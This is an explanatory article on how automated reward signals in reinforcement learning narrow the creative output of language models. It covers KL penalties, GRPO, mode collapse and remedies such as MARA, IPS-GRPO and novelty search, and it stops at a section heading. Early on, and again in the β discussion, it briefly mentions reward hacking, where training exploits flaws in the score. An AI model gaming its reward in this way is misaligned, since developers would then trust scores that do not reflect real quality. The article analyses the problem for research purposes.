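# Reward design for open-ended creativity: can automated reward signals support creative exploration without narrowing it?

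## Creative tasks, reward signals and what narrowing means

Developers improve language models partly by scoring what they write. A program gives each piece of writing a number, called an automated reward signal, and training makes high-scoring writing more likely. This works well on tasks where an answer is right or wrong. It works less well for creative tasks, because a request for a poem or a joke has many good answers, and models trained this way tend to keep giving the same few. Reward design for creativity is the attempt to choose scores, and ways of using them, that raise quality without narrowing the range of answers.

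In the opening figure of *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" and gives the same joke each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged." The joke is fine, and someone who asked only once would have no complaint. But the model can produce others. When asked for five jokes with a probability attached to each, it gives five different ones, including "depresso" for sad coffee and a cold brew that took a gap year to find itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition mainly to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text when quality is equal, while other researchers blame the reward model or the training method.

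### How a score changes a model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy, and they use the same word for the model being trained. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), which produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn the base model into an assistant. Usually they fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the policy generates outputs, and a single number for each, called the reward, determines which outputs become more probable.

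A program can compute the reward for a maths problem by checking the answer, but no such check exists for a joke. Developers therefore collect human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Alternatively, they use a language model as a judge to grade the outputs. Either score is a proxy for human preference, and training will raise it by whatever means work, including exploiting flaws in the measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

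As a restraint, developers keep a copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term averages, over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference model. β sets the term's weight. Suppose the reference model tells the mugged joke 10% of the time and the trained policy tells it every time. The divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the penalty in this formula is about 0.09. If the mugged joke scores even 0.11 above the alternatives, a policy that always tells it has a higher reward after the penalty than the reference model does. Whether 0.11 is a small gap depends on the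 scale of the rewards, but the penalty clearly discourages collapse without forbidding it.

Many experiments on creative training use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older method, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate how well an output ought to score. GRPO drops the extra model and compares outputs with each other. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs (64 in the original experiments), the reward model scores them all, and each output receives an advantage:

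advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the output's own reward. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how much any one update can gain from a large shift in probability. With four coffee jokes and invented scores, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation 1.41:

| Joke | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
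|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets mugged | 9 | +2 | +1.41 |
| A latte love | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Depresso | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold brew's gap year | 5 | −2 | −1.41 |

(Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the deviation, which turns 1.41 into 1.22. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate.)

If the scores are instead 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, the gaps are twenty times smaller, but the advantages are exactly the same as before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for questions with right answers. When nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. On a creative prompt, several outputs may be about equally good, so dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny preference affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

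A second consequence is that GRPO can lose its training signal. If all four outputs are the mugged joke, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) GRPO therefore needs variety among the outputs to learn from the reward, but it may also reduce that variety.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly define a creative thing as one that is both original and effective, a definition Runco and Jaeger set out in 2012. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the reason for the second condition to Kant, who observed that there can be original nonsense.

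Some philosophers reject the value condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they have suffered much. They argue that it may be creative even though it is bad at torture. Berys Gaut takes a middle position, that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Gaut's version seems about right for reward design. If a score ignored value and rewarded only novelty, random letters would score highest, so a score for jokes has to track whether a joke is good as a joke.

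Novelty also needs a reference point, and the usual distinctions come from the philosopher Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) when it is new to the person who had it, and H-creative (historically creative) when nobody had thought of it before. Newton's calculus would have been P-creative even if Leibniz had developed it first.

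She also sorts creativity by how new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of an accepted style. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Kekulé could propose a ring for benzene only by giving up the assumption that organic molecules were strings.

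The coffee joke is combinational, and computers were making jokes of that type long before language models. Boden discusses JAPE, a 1997 program that built punning riddles from nine types of template and a network of over 30,000 word entries. One of its riddles was "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Boden writes that such programs can easily produce new combinations "until kingdom come", and that the hard part is pruning them down to the ones worth having. She was describing systems with very little knowledge of the world, which is no longer the situation, but the pruning is still needed and reward signals now do it.

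In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models. They settle for P-creativity because H-creativity is nearly impossible to confirm outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. Confirming P-creativity requires only a record of what the model has written before. They recast originality as deviation, the distance of an output from a reference set such as the model's usual answers, and effectiveness as quality. An output is creative when it has both deviation and quality.

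They then separately define a system as creative when it reliably produces outputs that are each creative and differ from one another. To measure this, they discard every output that falls below the thresholds for deviation and quality, then measure the spread of the rest. A system that produces five copies of the same startling, excellent joke would therefore score poorly.

Diversity, meaning how much the outputs for one prompt differ from each other, is a different quantity from deviation. A model that writes fifty different coffee puns, all of its usual sort, has diversity but hardly any deviation, while a model that keeps repeating one bizarre coffee joke has deviation but no diversity. Real systems can also gain one without the other. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to push models away from their habitual ideas. It found that some prompting strategies made individual ideas more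 novel and rarer, but the solutions as a whole stayed clustered, mostly around digital technology.

### Three things that go by the name of narrowing

Complaints about narrowing run together at least three different losses.

Exploration, meaning trying outputs or directions not yet known to score well, can fall during training. This sense is looser than Boden's, in which exploration takes place within an accepted style. The reward can act only on what the policy tries. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) documents a loss of exploration in a model trained to rewrite sentences to make them harder for machines to translate. One original sentence predicted that Guinness would lose its cool this year and ended "Cheers to that!" At step 500, the rewrite described an iconic stout's mystique losing its edge. The outputs began to converge after step 2000, the phrase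 "high-five to that" had appeared by step 2500, and at step 3000 the model wrote almost nothing except "high-five", repeatedly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to watch three quantities during a run: the entropy of the responses (how widely the policy spreads its probability), the share of word sequences that are unique, and the width of the reward distribution. If all three drop at once, the run has a collapse problem.

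Another kind of variety is how much finished outputs differ from one another, which a user sees by asking the same thing several times. Researchers call the loss of this variety "diversity collapse", or "mode collapse" when a few outputs have nearly all the probability. The mugged joke is one example. Another is a lighthouse keeper named Elias who recurs in generated stories and gives *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) its title. In *Persona Generators* (2026), the jokes from most of the baseline methods clustered around skeletons, atoms, a snail walking into a car dealership and somebody called Old Man Hemlock.

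Sameness across users refers to how similar the work of a whole population is. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people creating with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity across users, which was stronger in tasks that constrained the subject matter.

Switching to a different model may not help much, either. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The researchers criticize the claim that models have converged on a "hivemind". They also found a long tail of rarer comparisons, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

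Any of these losses can occur without the other two. In the translation experiment, exploration had collapsed by step 3000, but a developer who released the step-500 checkpoint would give every user a model that still wrote varied sentences.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared people who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for artists. Individual ChatGPT users had ideas about as varied as those of individual card users, but ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike than ideas from different card users.

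Conversely, if every user had a personalised model that always told the same joke, but a different joke from everyone else's, no user would get any variety, though the population would. Such narrowing needn't involve lost exploration, because a model can become repetitive before reinforcement learning begins, when it has no exploration to lose. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, at successive stages of its post-training. After fine-tuning on examples, but before any reinforcement learning, the model already wrote stories that were more alike than people's.

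### Comparing machine stories with human ones

Thennal D K and Hatzel took their human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. They kept stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, and used pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second author was unlikely to have borrowed from the first. That left 44 prompts. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, three mid-sized open models and three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

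Annotators read a reference story and two candidates, then picked the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. They were not asked to rate creativity. Human annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these triplets and agreed with each other 86% of the time. An automatic method labelled the full set of 53,240 triplets. It used a model to break each story into themes, actions and outcomes, then compared these numerically, and it matched the human annotators in 82% of judgements.

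The main figure is self-similarity, which is how often a candidate from the same source as the reference is the closer one to it. It was between 80% and 90% for most of the models, 73.9% for Kimi K2.5, 62.6% for the OLMo model that was only fine-tuned, and 30.8% for humans.

That last number is below the 50% expected by chance, which means a person's story was usually closer to some machine's story than to another person's story on the same prompt. If the stories were plotted as points, the human ones would be scattered and the machine ones bunched near the middle, so almost any human story would be closer to the bunch than to another human story. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe the models as converging on a "mean" narrative, a passable approximation of any one human story that lacks the differences between human stories.

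The percentages depend on which other sources are in the pool, though, so they don't measure absolute variety. With a language model as the annotator and only its most confident judgements counted, human self-similarity was 6.8% against the four leading models and 50.0%, an even split, against the small OLMo checkpoints. Thennal D K and Hatzel attribute the even split to the OLMo stories being so unlike human ones that a person's story is about as far from them as from another person's. The comparison is also between a group of people and individual models, since two human stories have two authors while a model's two stories have one. This is the right comparison for sameness across users, because two people who give the same premise to the same model get two stories from one source, but it would be an unfair measure of how inventive a single human writer is compared with a single model.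 This objection doesn't apply to the result across models, where a story by one model was far closer to a story by a different model than to a human one.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested whether users could get the variety back by asking for it, using a demanding form of negative prompting. They had a pool of models take turns writing stories, gave each one all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the stories remained much closer to each other than to human stories.

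They also varied temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% in the OLMo model that had only been fine-tuned, but had little effect on the checkpoints that had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. They ran this test only on the small OLMo models, so it doesn't show whether the large models behave the same way. The results fit an older finding from *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) that higher temperature went with less coherent and slightly more novel stories.

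Prompting may still help. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for several candidates with their probabilities raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They measured how much the texts differed in meaning, whereas Thennal D K and Hatzel compared whole plots, and the two studies also used different prompts. A model may well vary its wording and setting when asked but keep the same plot.

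### Where researchers disagree

There are roughly six positions on what reward design can do about narrowing. The most pessimistic is that maximising any reward causes narrowing, whatever the reward measures. Another group would have search pursue novelty directly and keep an archive of the best output found in each of many different kinds, which is known as quality-diversity search. Others build variety into the reward, so that an output scores higher when it differs from the rest of its group. Albalak and colleagues want to reward the process that leads to creative work rather than the individual works. Some think the weak part is the judge of quality, and that a reward able to recognise good work of many kinds would solve most of the problem. Others doubt that any automated signal is enough to judge the work, and want people to keep choosing and steering while it is under way.

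## The view that maximising reward narrows by construction

Two papers attribute diversity collapse to the training objective itself, whereas many explanations attribute it to something a developer could fix without changing the objective, such as too little exploration or a badly chosen setting. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) finds that, under common settings, training that worked perfectly would produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies the path that training takes, and argues that outputs which are already common crowd out the rest even when they are no better. The first paper's mathematics is correct. The second identifies a real effect, but its conclusion is stronger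 than its theorem supports.

### The policy that perfect training would produce

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model and R(y) for its reward. Summed over all possible outputs, the usual objective of average reward minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Taking −β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

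J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is always positive but doesn't add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible policy is therefore π* and no other. Researchers knew this formula already, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also proves it. GX-Chen and colleagues use it to work out how varied the best policy is, by comparing two outputs so that Z cancels:

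log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

In other words, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). For two stories, A and B:

| Starting odds | Scores | β | Odds after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | A 0.9, B 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 for A |
| Even | A 0.9, B 0.8 | 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 for A |
| 10 to 1 for A | Equal | Any | 10 to 1 for A |
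| 10 to 1 for A | A 0.8, B 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 to 1 for A |
| 10 to 1 for A | A 0.8, B 0.9 | 0.01 | about 2,200 to 1 for B |

Small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that setting the odds favour a response with reward 0.9 over one with reward 0.8 by more than 10^43 to 1. If a judge scores two good stories 0.1 apart, the gap may be little more than noise, but the best policy would still almost never produce the lower-scoring one.

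A larger β limits this narrowing but also weakens the preference for high-scoring stories. With β = 1, if all stories were equally likely before training, one scoring 0.9 would be only 1.1 times as likely as one scoring 0.8, but a story scoring 0.1 would still appear nearly half as often as the one scoring 0.9. Experiments on mathematical reasoning show a similar trade-off. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method. *SAGE* (2026) reports that loosening the penalty can widen the range of solutions a model finds, but often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or worse single answers.

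In the coffee joke example, β was a moderate 0.04 and the mugged joke's reward was 0.11 higher. Always telling that joke scored higher than the reference model, but the formula's best policy tells it only about 63% of the time, so even perfect training would leave some room for the joke about cold brew's gap year.

GRPO complicates these sums by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. For the four jokes with nearly equal scores, the standard deviation was 0.07, so dividing by it makes the gaps fourteen times larger. For that update, this is equivalent to making β fourteen times smaller. A developer who sets β at 0.04 may therefore be training with a much weaker restraint than the same β would give without the division.

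When two stories have equal scores, β has no effect on their odds. If the reference model produces story A ten times as often as story B, so does the best policy. Reinforcement learning that scores all of a model's decent stories equally therefore leaves the balance among them unchanged. It doesn't narrow the balance, but it also won't restore variety that fine-tuning has already removed, as it did in the small OLMo model.

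β also does something less obvious than control variety. In the last two rows of the table, the rarer story is the better one, and it overtakes the familiar story only when β is low enough. The two are level at β = 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula put the switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did change its preference somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10. So a low β can help an unusual, excellent story get past a familiar one, but if β is much lower still, that story then takes nearly everything.

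### Do common outputs crowd out the rest?

Sinha and colleagues leave the penalty aside and consider training on average reward alone, called the expected return. Their model has a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability p_i and a fixed reward r_i. The advantage of an outcome, a_i, is its reward minus the current average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The policy has one adjustable number per outcome, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

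The slope of the average reward with respect to logit i works out as p_i·a_i. The probability appears because an outcome can affect the average only as often as the policy produces it. If training follows the slope exactly, each logit changes at that rate. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

A familiar story can therefore extend its lead over a better one. Suppose the familiar story has probability 0.5 and scores 0.8, a fresher story has probability 0.05 and scores 0.9, and a bad story has probability 0.45 and scores 0.2. The average score is 0.535. The fresher story has the larger advantage (0.365 against 0.265), but multiplying by the probabilities gives about 0.13 for the familiar story and 0.02 for the fresher one, so the familiar story's lead grows. With exact updates this eventually reverses,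 because the familiar story has a negative advantage once the average passes 0.8. In real training, however, the policy may have stopped producing the fresher story by then.

Sinha and colleagues go further, arguing that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse onto a small subset is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. I don't think the equation supports that, and two simple cases show why.

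If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and exact updates change nothing. Any drift must come from sampling noise, since a method that reinforces each rewarded sample will favour whatever it happens to draw. GRPO doesn't have this drift either, because it gets no signal from a group with equal rewards.

Suppose two outcomes tie for best with a reward of 1 and a third scores 0, and their starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2, so the more common one gains on the other. But that advantage always equals the probability of the bad outcome, which shrinks during training. The odds between the tied outcomes, by the equation, go from 1.7 to 1 at the start to about 3 to 1 when the bad outcome has fallen to 2%, and about 7 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.2%. The fall from 2% to 0.2% takes roughly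 eight times as long as the fall from 20% to 2%. The odds keep growing, but no faster than about the square root of training time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

More precisely, as Dymetman explains, a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same average reward as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. The objective doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the update rule and chance.

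Collapse between tied answers does happen in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β values, the trained model gave only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula for the best policy, though, 1 and 2 should keep their starting odds whatever β is. The formula also can't explain why runs with the same starting odds ended on different numbers, so the path of training must matter too. Sinha and colleagues are right to study that path, even though their theorem doesn't show that collapse is inevitable.

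### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, provided the objective remains expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective. In the example with two tied outcomes, the penalty would eventually return their odds to those under the reference model. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the milder and more defensible claim that a penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

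*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every output a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak. A story with odds of 22,000 to 1 against it meets the guarantee, yet a user who asks for five stories will almost certainly not see it.

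The theoretically best policy can also differ from the best policy a given model can represent. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three valid (scoring 1) and two invalid (scoring 0). As β approaches zero, the ideal policy splits its probability among the valid outputs 20/44/36, the same proportions as in the base model. Suppose the model can't reach that policy and can only approximate it. One candidate stays close to the ideal split but produces invalid outputs 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and produces invalid outputs only 2% of the time. With his numbers, the second candidate scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.064.

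The same thing could happen with jokes. A model that can't reliably predict which unusual jokes will work can raise its average score by telling a safe one more often, even if every joke that works gets the same reward.

### Raising the reward of unlikely outputs

If the target is too narrow, one remedy is to choose a different target. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as good. Among the sampled outputs above the threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good output y then receives a new reward:

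new reward(y) = R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Outputs below the threshold keep their old reward. Good outputs get a larger bonus the less probable they were to begin with. Putting the new reward into the formula for π* shows that this bonus exactly cancels the starting disadvantage. If one good story starts out ten times as probable as another, the two end up equally probable. With β at 0.1, this takes a bonus of only 0.23 for the less probable story.

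In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often while still learning the format. The more relevant test for creative work used Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers trained on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model:

| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers out of 10 | Difference in meaning |
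|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 ± 0.009 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |

These gains are small next to the error bars, especially for the version with the usual penalty. GRPO barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so by that measure there was little collapse to repair. Answers did become closer in meaning after training, but MARA didn't reverse this.

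The researchers also tried MARA on drug discovery, where a chemical language model writes molecules as strings of text. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. But MARA's molecules were less varied, scoring 59 to REINVENT's 67 on a measure of how many structurally distinct regions they covered.

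### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

Sinha and colleagues try to prevent this narrowing by removing the probability that multiplies each update. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates that probability from the group of sampled outputs, with a floor so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards, and then proceeds as standard GRPO.

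Suppose three of four sampled jokes are the mugged joke, one is "depresso", and all score 1. Under ordinary GRPO, this group provides no training signal. IPS-GRPO divides the mugged joke's reward by 0.75 and depresso's by 0.25, giving 1.33 and 4. The advantages become −0.58 for each copy of the mugged joke and +1.73 for depresso, so training shifts probability towards the rarer joke.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, with exact frequencies and no KL penalty or further normalisation, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward. If the only two possible stories scored 0.9 and 0.8, their probabilities would be 53% and 47%. This keeps both stories likely, but proportional sampling is a poor target when most possible outputs are bad. If ten kinds of joke scored 0.9 and a thousand kinds scored 0.1, the ten good kinds would share about 8% of the probability. A KL penalty could help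 by keeping the policy near a competent reference model, and so could giving bad jokes zero reward.

The experiments mostly used rewards of that sort. HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, gives a point for each valid answer and nothing for an invalid one. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, another small language model, on three types of puzzle and measured what share of the valid answers it could find:

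| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's and come from tasks where the program can list every valid answer. But they depend on the settings. On the causal puzzles, IPS-GRPO found only 17.6% of the answers with groups of four, and its results with larger groups rose and fell unevenly as the frequency floor changed.

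IPS-GRPO also did well at designing molecules, finding 7,371 high-scoring ones while REINVENT found 5,695. This doesn't show that IPS-GRPO is better than MARA, because the molecules in the two papers had to bind to different proteins, and the parts of the reward were combined differently.

A grid experiment shows more directly what IPS-GRPO changes. Two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 routes led to one and seven to the other. GRPO, even with a bonus for randomness, reached the destination with more routes nearly 100% of the time. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both, although it still settled on a few routes to each. For stories, the equivalent would be a model that keeps several plots but tells each in much the same way.

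### Matching the policy to a target

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs, so a policy can miss a good output without a large penalty. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs and penalises a policy heavily for missing any of them. Computing forward KL would require samples from the target, which nobody has, so their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), approximates it within each group.

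DMPO gives each output in the group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a setting like β. It then computes the policy's shares for the same outputs from their average log-probability per token, so that long outputs aren't penalised for their length. DMPO adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to GRPO as a penalty. Outputs with equal rewards have equal target shares, whereas the usual KL-regularised optimum would preserve any imbalance between them in the reference policy.

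On a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Li and colleagues also report a 2.0% gain in mathematical reasoning. They didn't test creative writing, and better solutions are only indirect evidence that DMPO produces more varied ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the importance of KL direction. They found that a forward KL penalty towards the reference model can also produce narrow policies, and that the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps matter more. This doesn't refute DMPO, which matches a target built from rewards instead of penalising distance from the reference model. But DMPO's target can also be narrow. With α at 0.01, it again gives a story scoring 0.9 about 22,000 times the probability of one scoring 0.8.

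### When the outcome is a story

IPS-GRPO requires a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same outcome. For the puzzles, a program checks whether two graphs or structures match exactly, and it treats logical expressions as equal if they differ only in trivial ways such as word order. There is no such test for stories. If only identical texts count as the same, the stories in a group will usually all be different, so each will have a frequency of one divided by the group size. Every reward is then multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, so IPS-GRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

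A developer could group stories by plot instead, perhaps using a breakdown like Thennal D K and Hatzel's into themes, actions and outcomes. The choice of groups would then determine which differences training protects. If all coffee puns counted as one outcome, the method would do nothing to preserve the difference between the mugged joke and depresso. If changing the barista's name counted as a new outcome, the model could earn the rarity reward by changing names.

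MARA doesn't need groups, but it has a related problem. It aims to make every text above the threshold equally likely, rather than every plot. If a familiar plot had a thousand acceptable tellings and a fresh one had ten, MARA's ideal policy would choose the familiar plot a hundred times as often. It would also make a story just above the threshold as likely as a masterpiece.

The distinction between texts and plots also makes the odds in the first table less alarming. Those odds compare individual texts, and there are so many possible stories that steep odds between two of them needn't mean that users keep seeing the same one. At β = 0.01, a story scoring 0.9 is 22,000 times as likely as any one story scoring 0.8 that started out equally likely. But if there are a million such alternatives, the higher-scoring story appears only about 2% of the time.

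The risk of narrowing is greater when a whole kind of story scores higher. If every story with a lighthouse keeper scored 0.1 more than every story without one, the odds of getting a lighthouse story would rise 22,000-fold, however many other stories were possible. A consistent bias in the reward, such as the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, would therefore narrow creative work much more than random disagreement about individual stories would.

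*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) reports that image-generation models trained with GRPO produce increasingly similar images late in training, and attributes this partly to scoring each image on its own. The formula for π* also assumes that an output's reward doesn't depend on what else the model produces, so it doesn't cover rewards that rise when an output differs from its neighbours.

Even for fixed rewards, the mathematics doesn't prove that maximising reward always narrows the results. MARA's new reward is a fixed score once the developer has chosen the anchor and the threshold, and the policy that maximises it under the KL penalty spreads its probability evenly over all outputs above that threshold. The proof applies to particular combinations of reward, reference model and β, many of them in common use. Finding out whether a better combination would make a model's stories more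 inventive takes experiments, and none of these papers had people read and judge the stories.

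## The view that search should pursue novelty and keep an archive

MARA, IPS-GRPO and DMPO are all meant to spread probability over more of the high-scoring outputs. Researchers in an older line of work doubt that the score should guide the search at all. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it, because the steps that lead there often look nothing like the goal and so score badly.

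Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them; you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate states stepping stones, and they call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal. The same problem arises when a robot learns to walk. If the reward is distance travelled, the best early attempt may be the one that falls farthest, and getting better at falling probably doesn't lead to walking.

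Writing may well be deceptive in this sense. An odd premise can make for a bad first draft, and a judge will score that draft below a competent version of a familiar plot. Training on those scores makes odd premises rarer before anyone has found out what they could become.

### Novelty search

Novelty search keeps the usual machinery of evolutionary computation, in which a population of candidates breeds with small random changes, but it replaces the score for progress with a score for being different. Each round goes like this:

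1. Run each candidate and record a short description of its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley use the place where it stops.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour.
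4. Add the candidate to the archive if ρ is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest ρ, and stop if one of them happens to have reached the goal.

With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 1 and 4 from its nearest neighbours, scores the average, 2. A robot that stops in an unvisited corridor, at distances of 25, 36 and 50, scores 37. The robot in the corridor is selected to reproduce, even if the corridor is farther from the exit. Once several robots have stopped there, the corridor is crowded too, and their archived positions lower the scores of robots in later generations that return to it.

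Lehman and Stanley tested this in simulated mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and the evolutionary method, NEAT, added connections to them over the generations. One set of runs rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, another for stopping somewhere new, and a third chose parents at random. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Nearness to goal | Random selection |
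|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 of 40 for nearness on the hard maze.) Rewarding nearness on that maze worked no better than choosing parents at random. Even on the medium maze, where both rewards always worked eventually, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the goal-based search about 56,000.

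The last row is the worrying one for creative work. With the outer walls gone, a robot could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to work because a task usually allows a limited number of distinct behaviours. Language has no such limit, and almost all of the endless strings of words that nobody has written are worthless.

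### The noisy television

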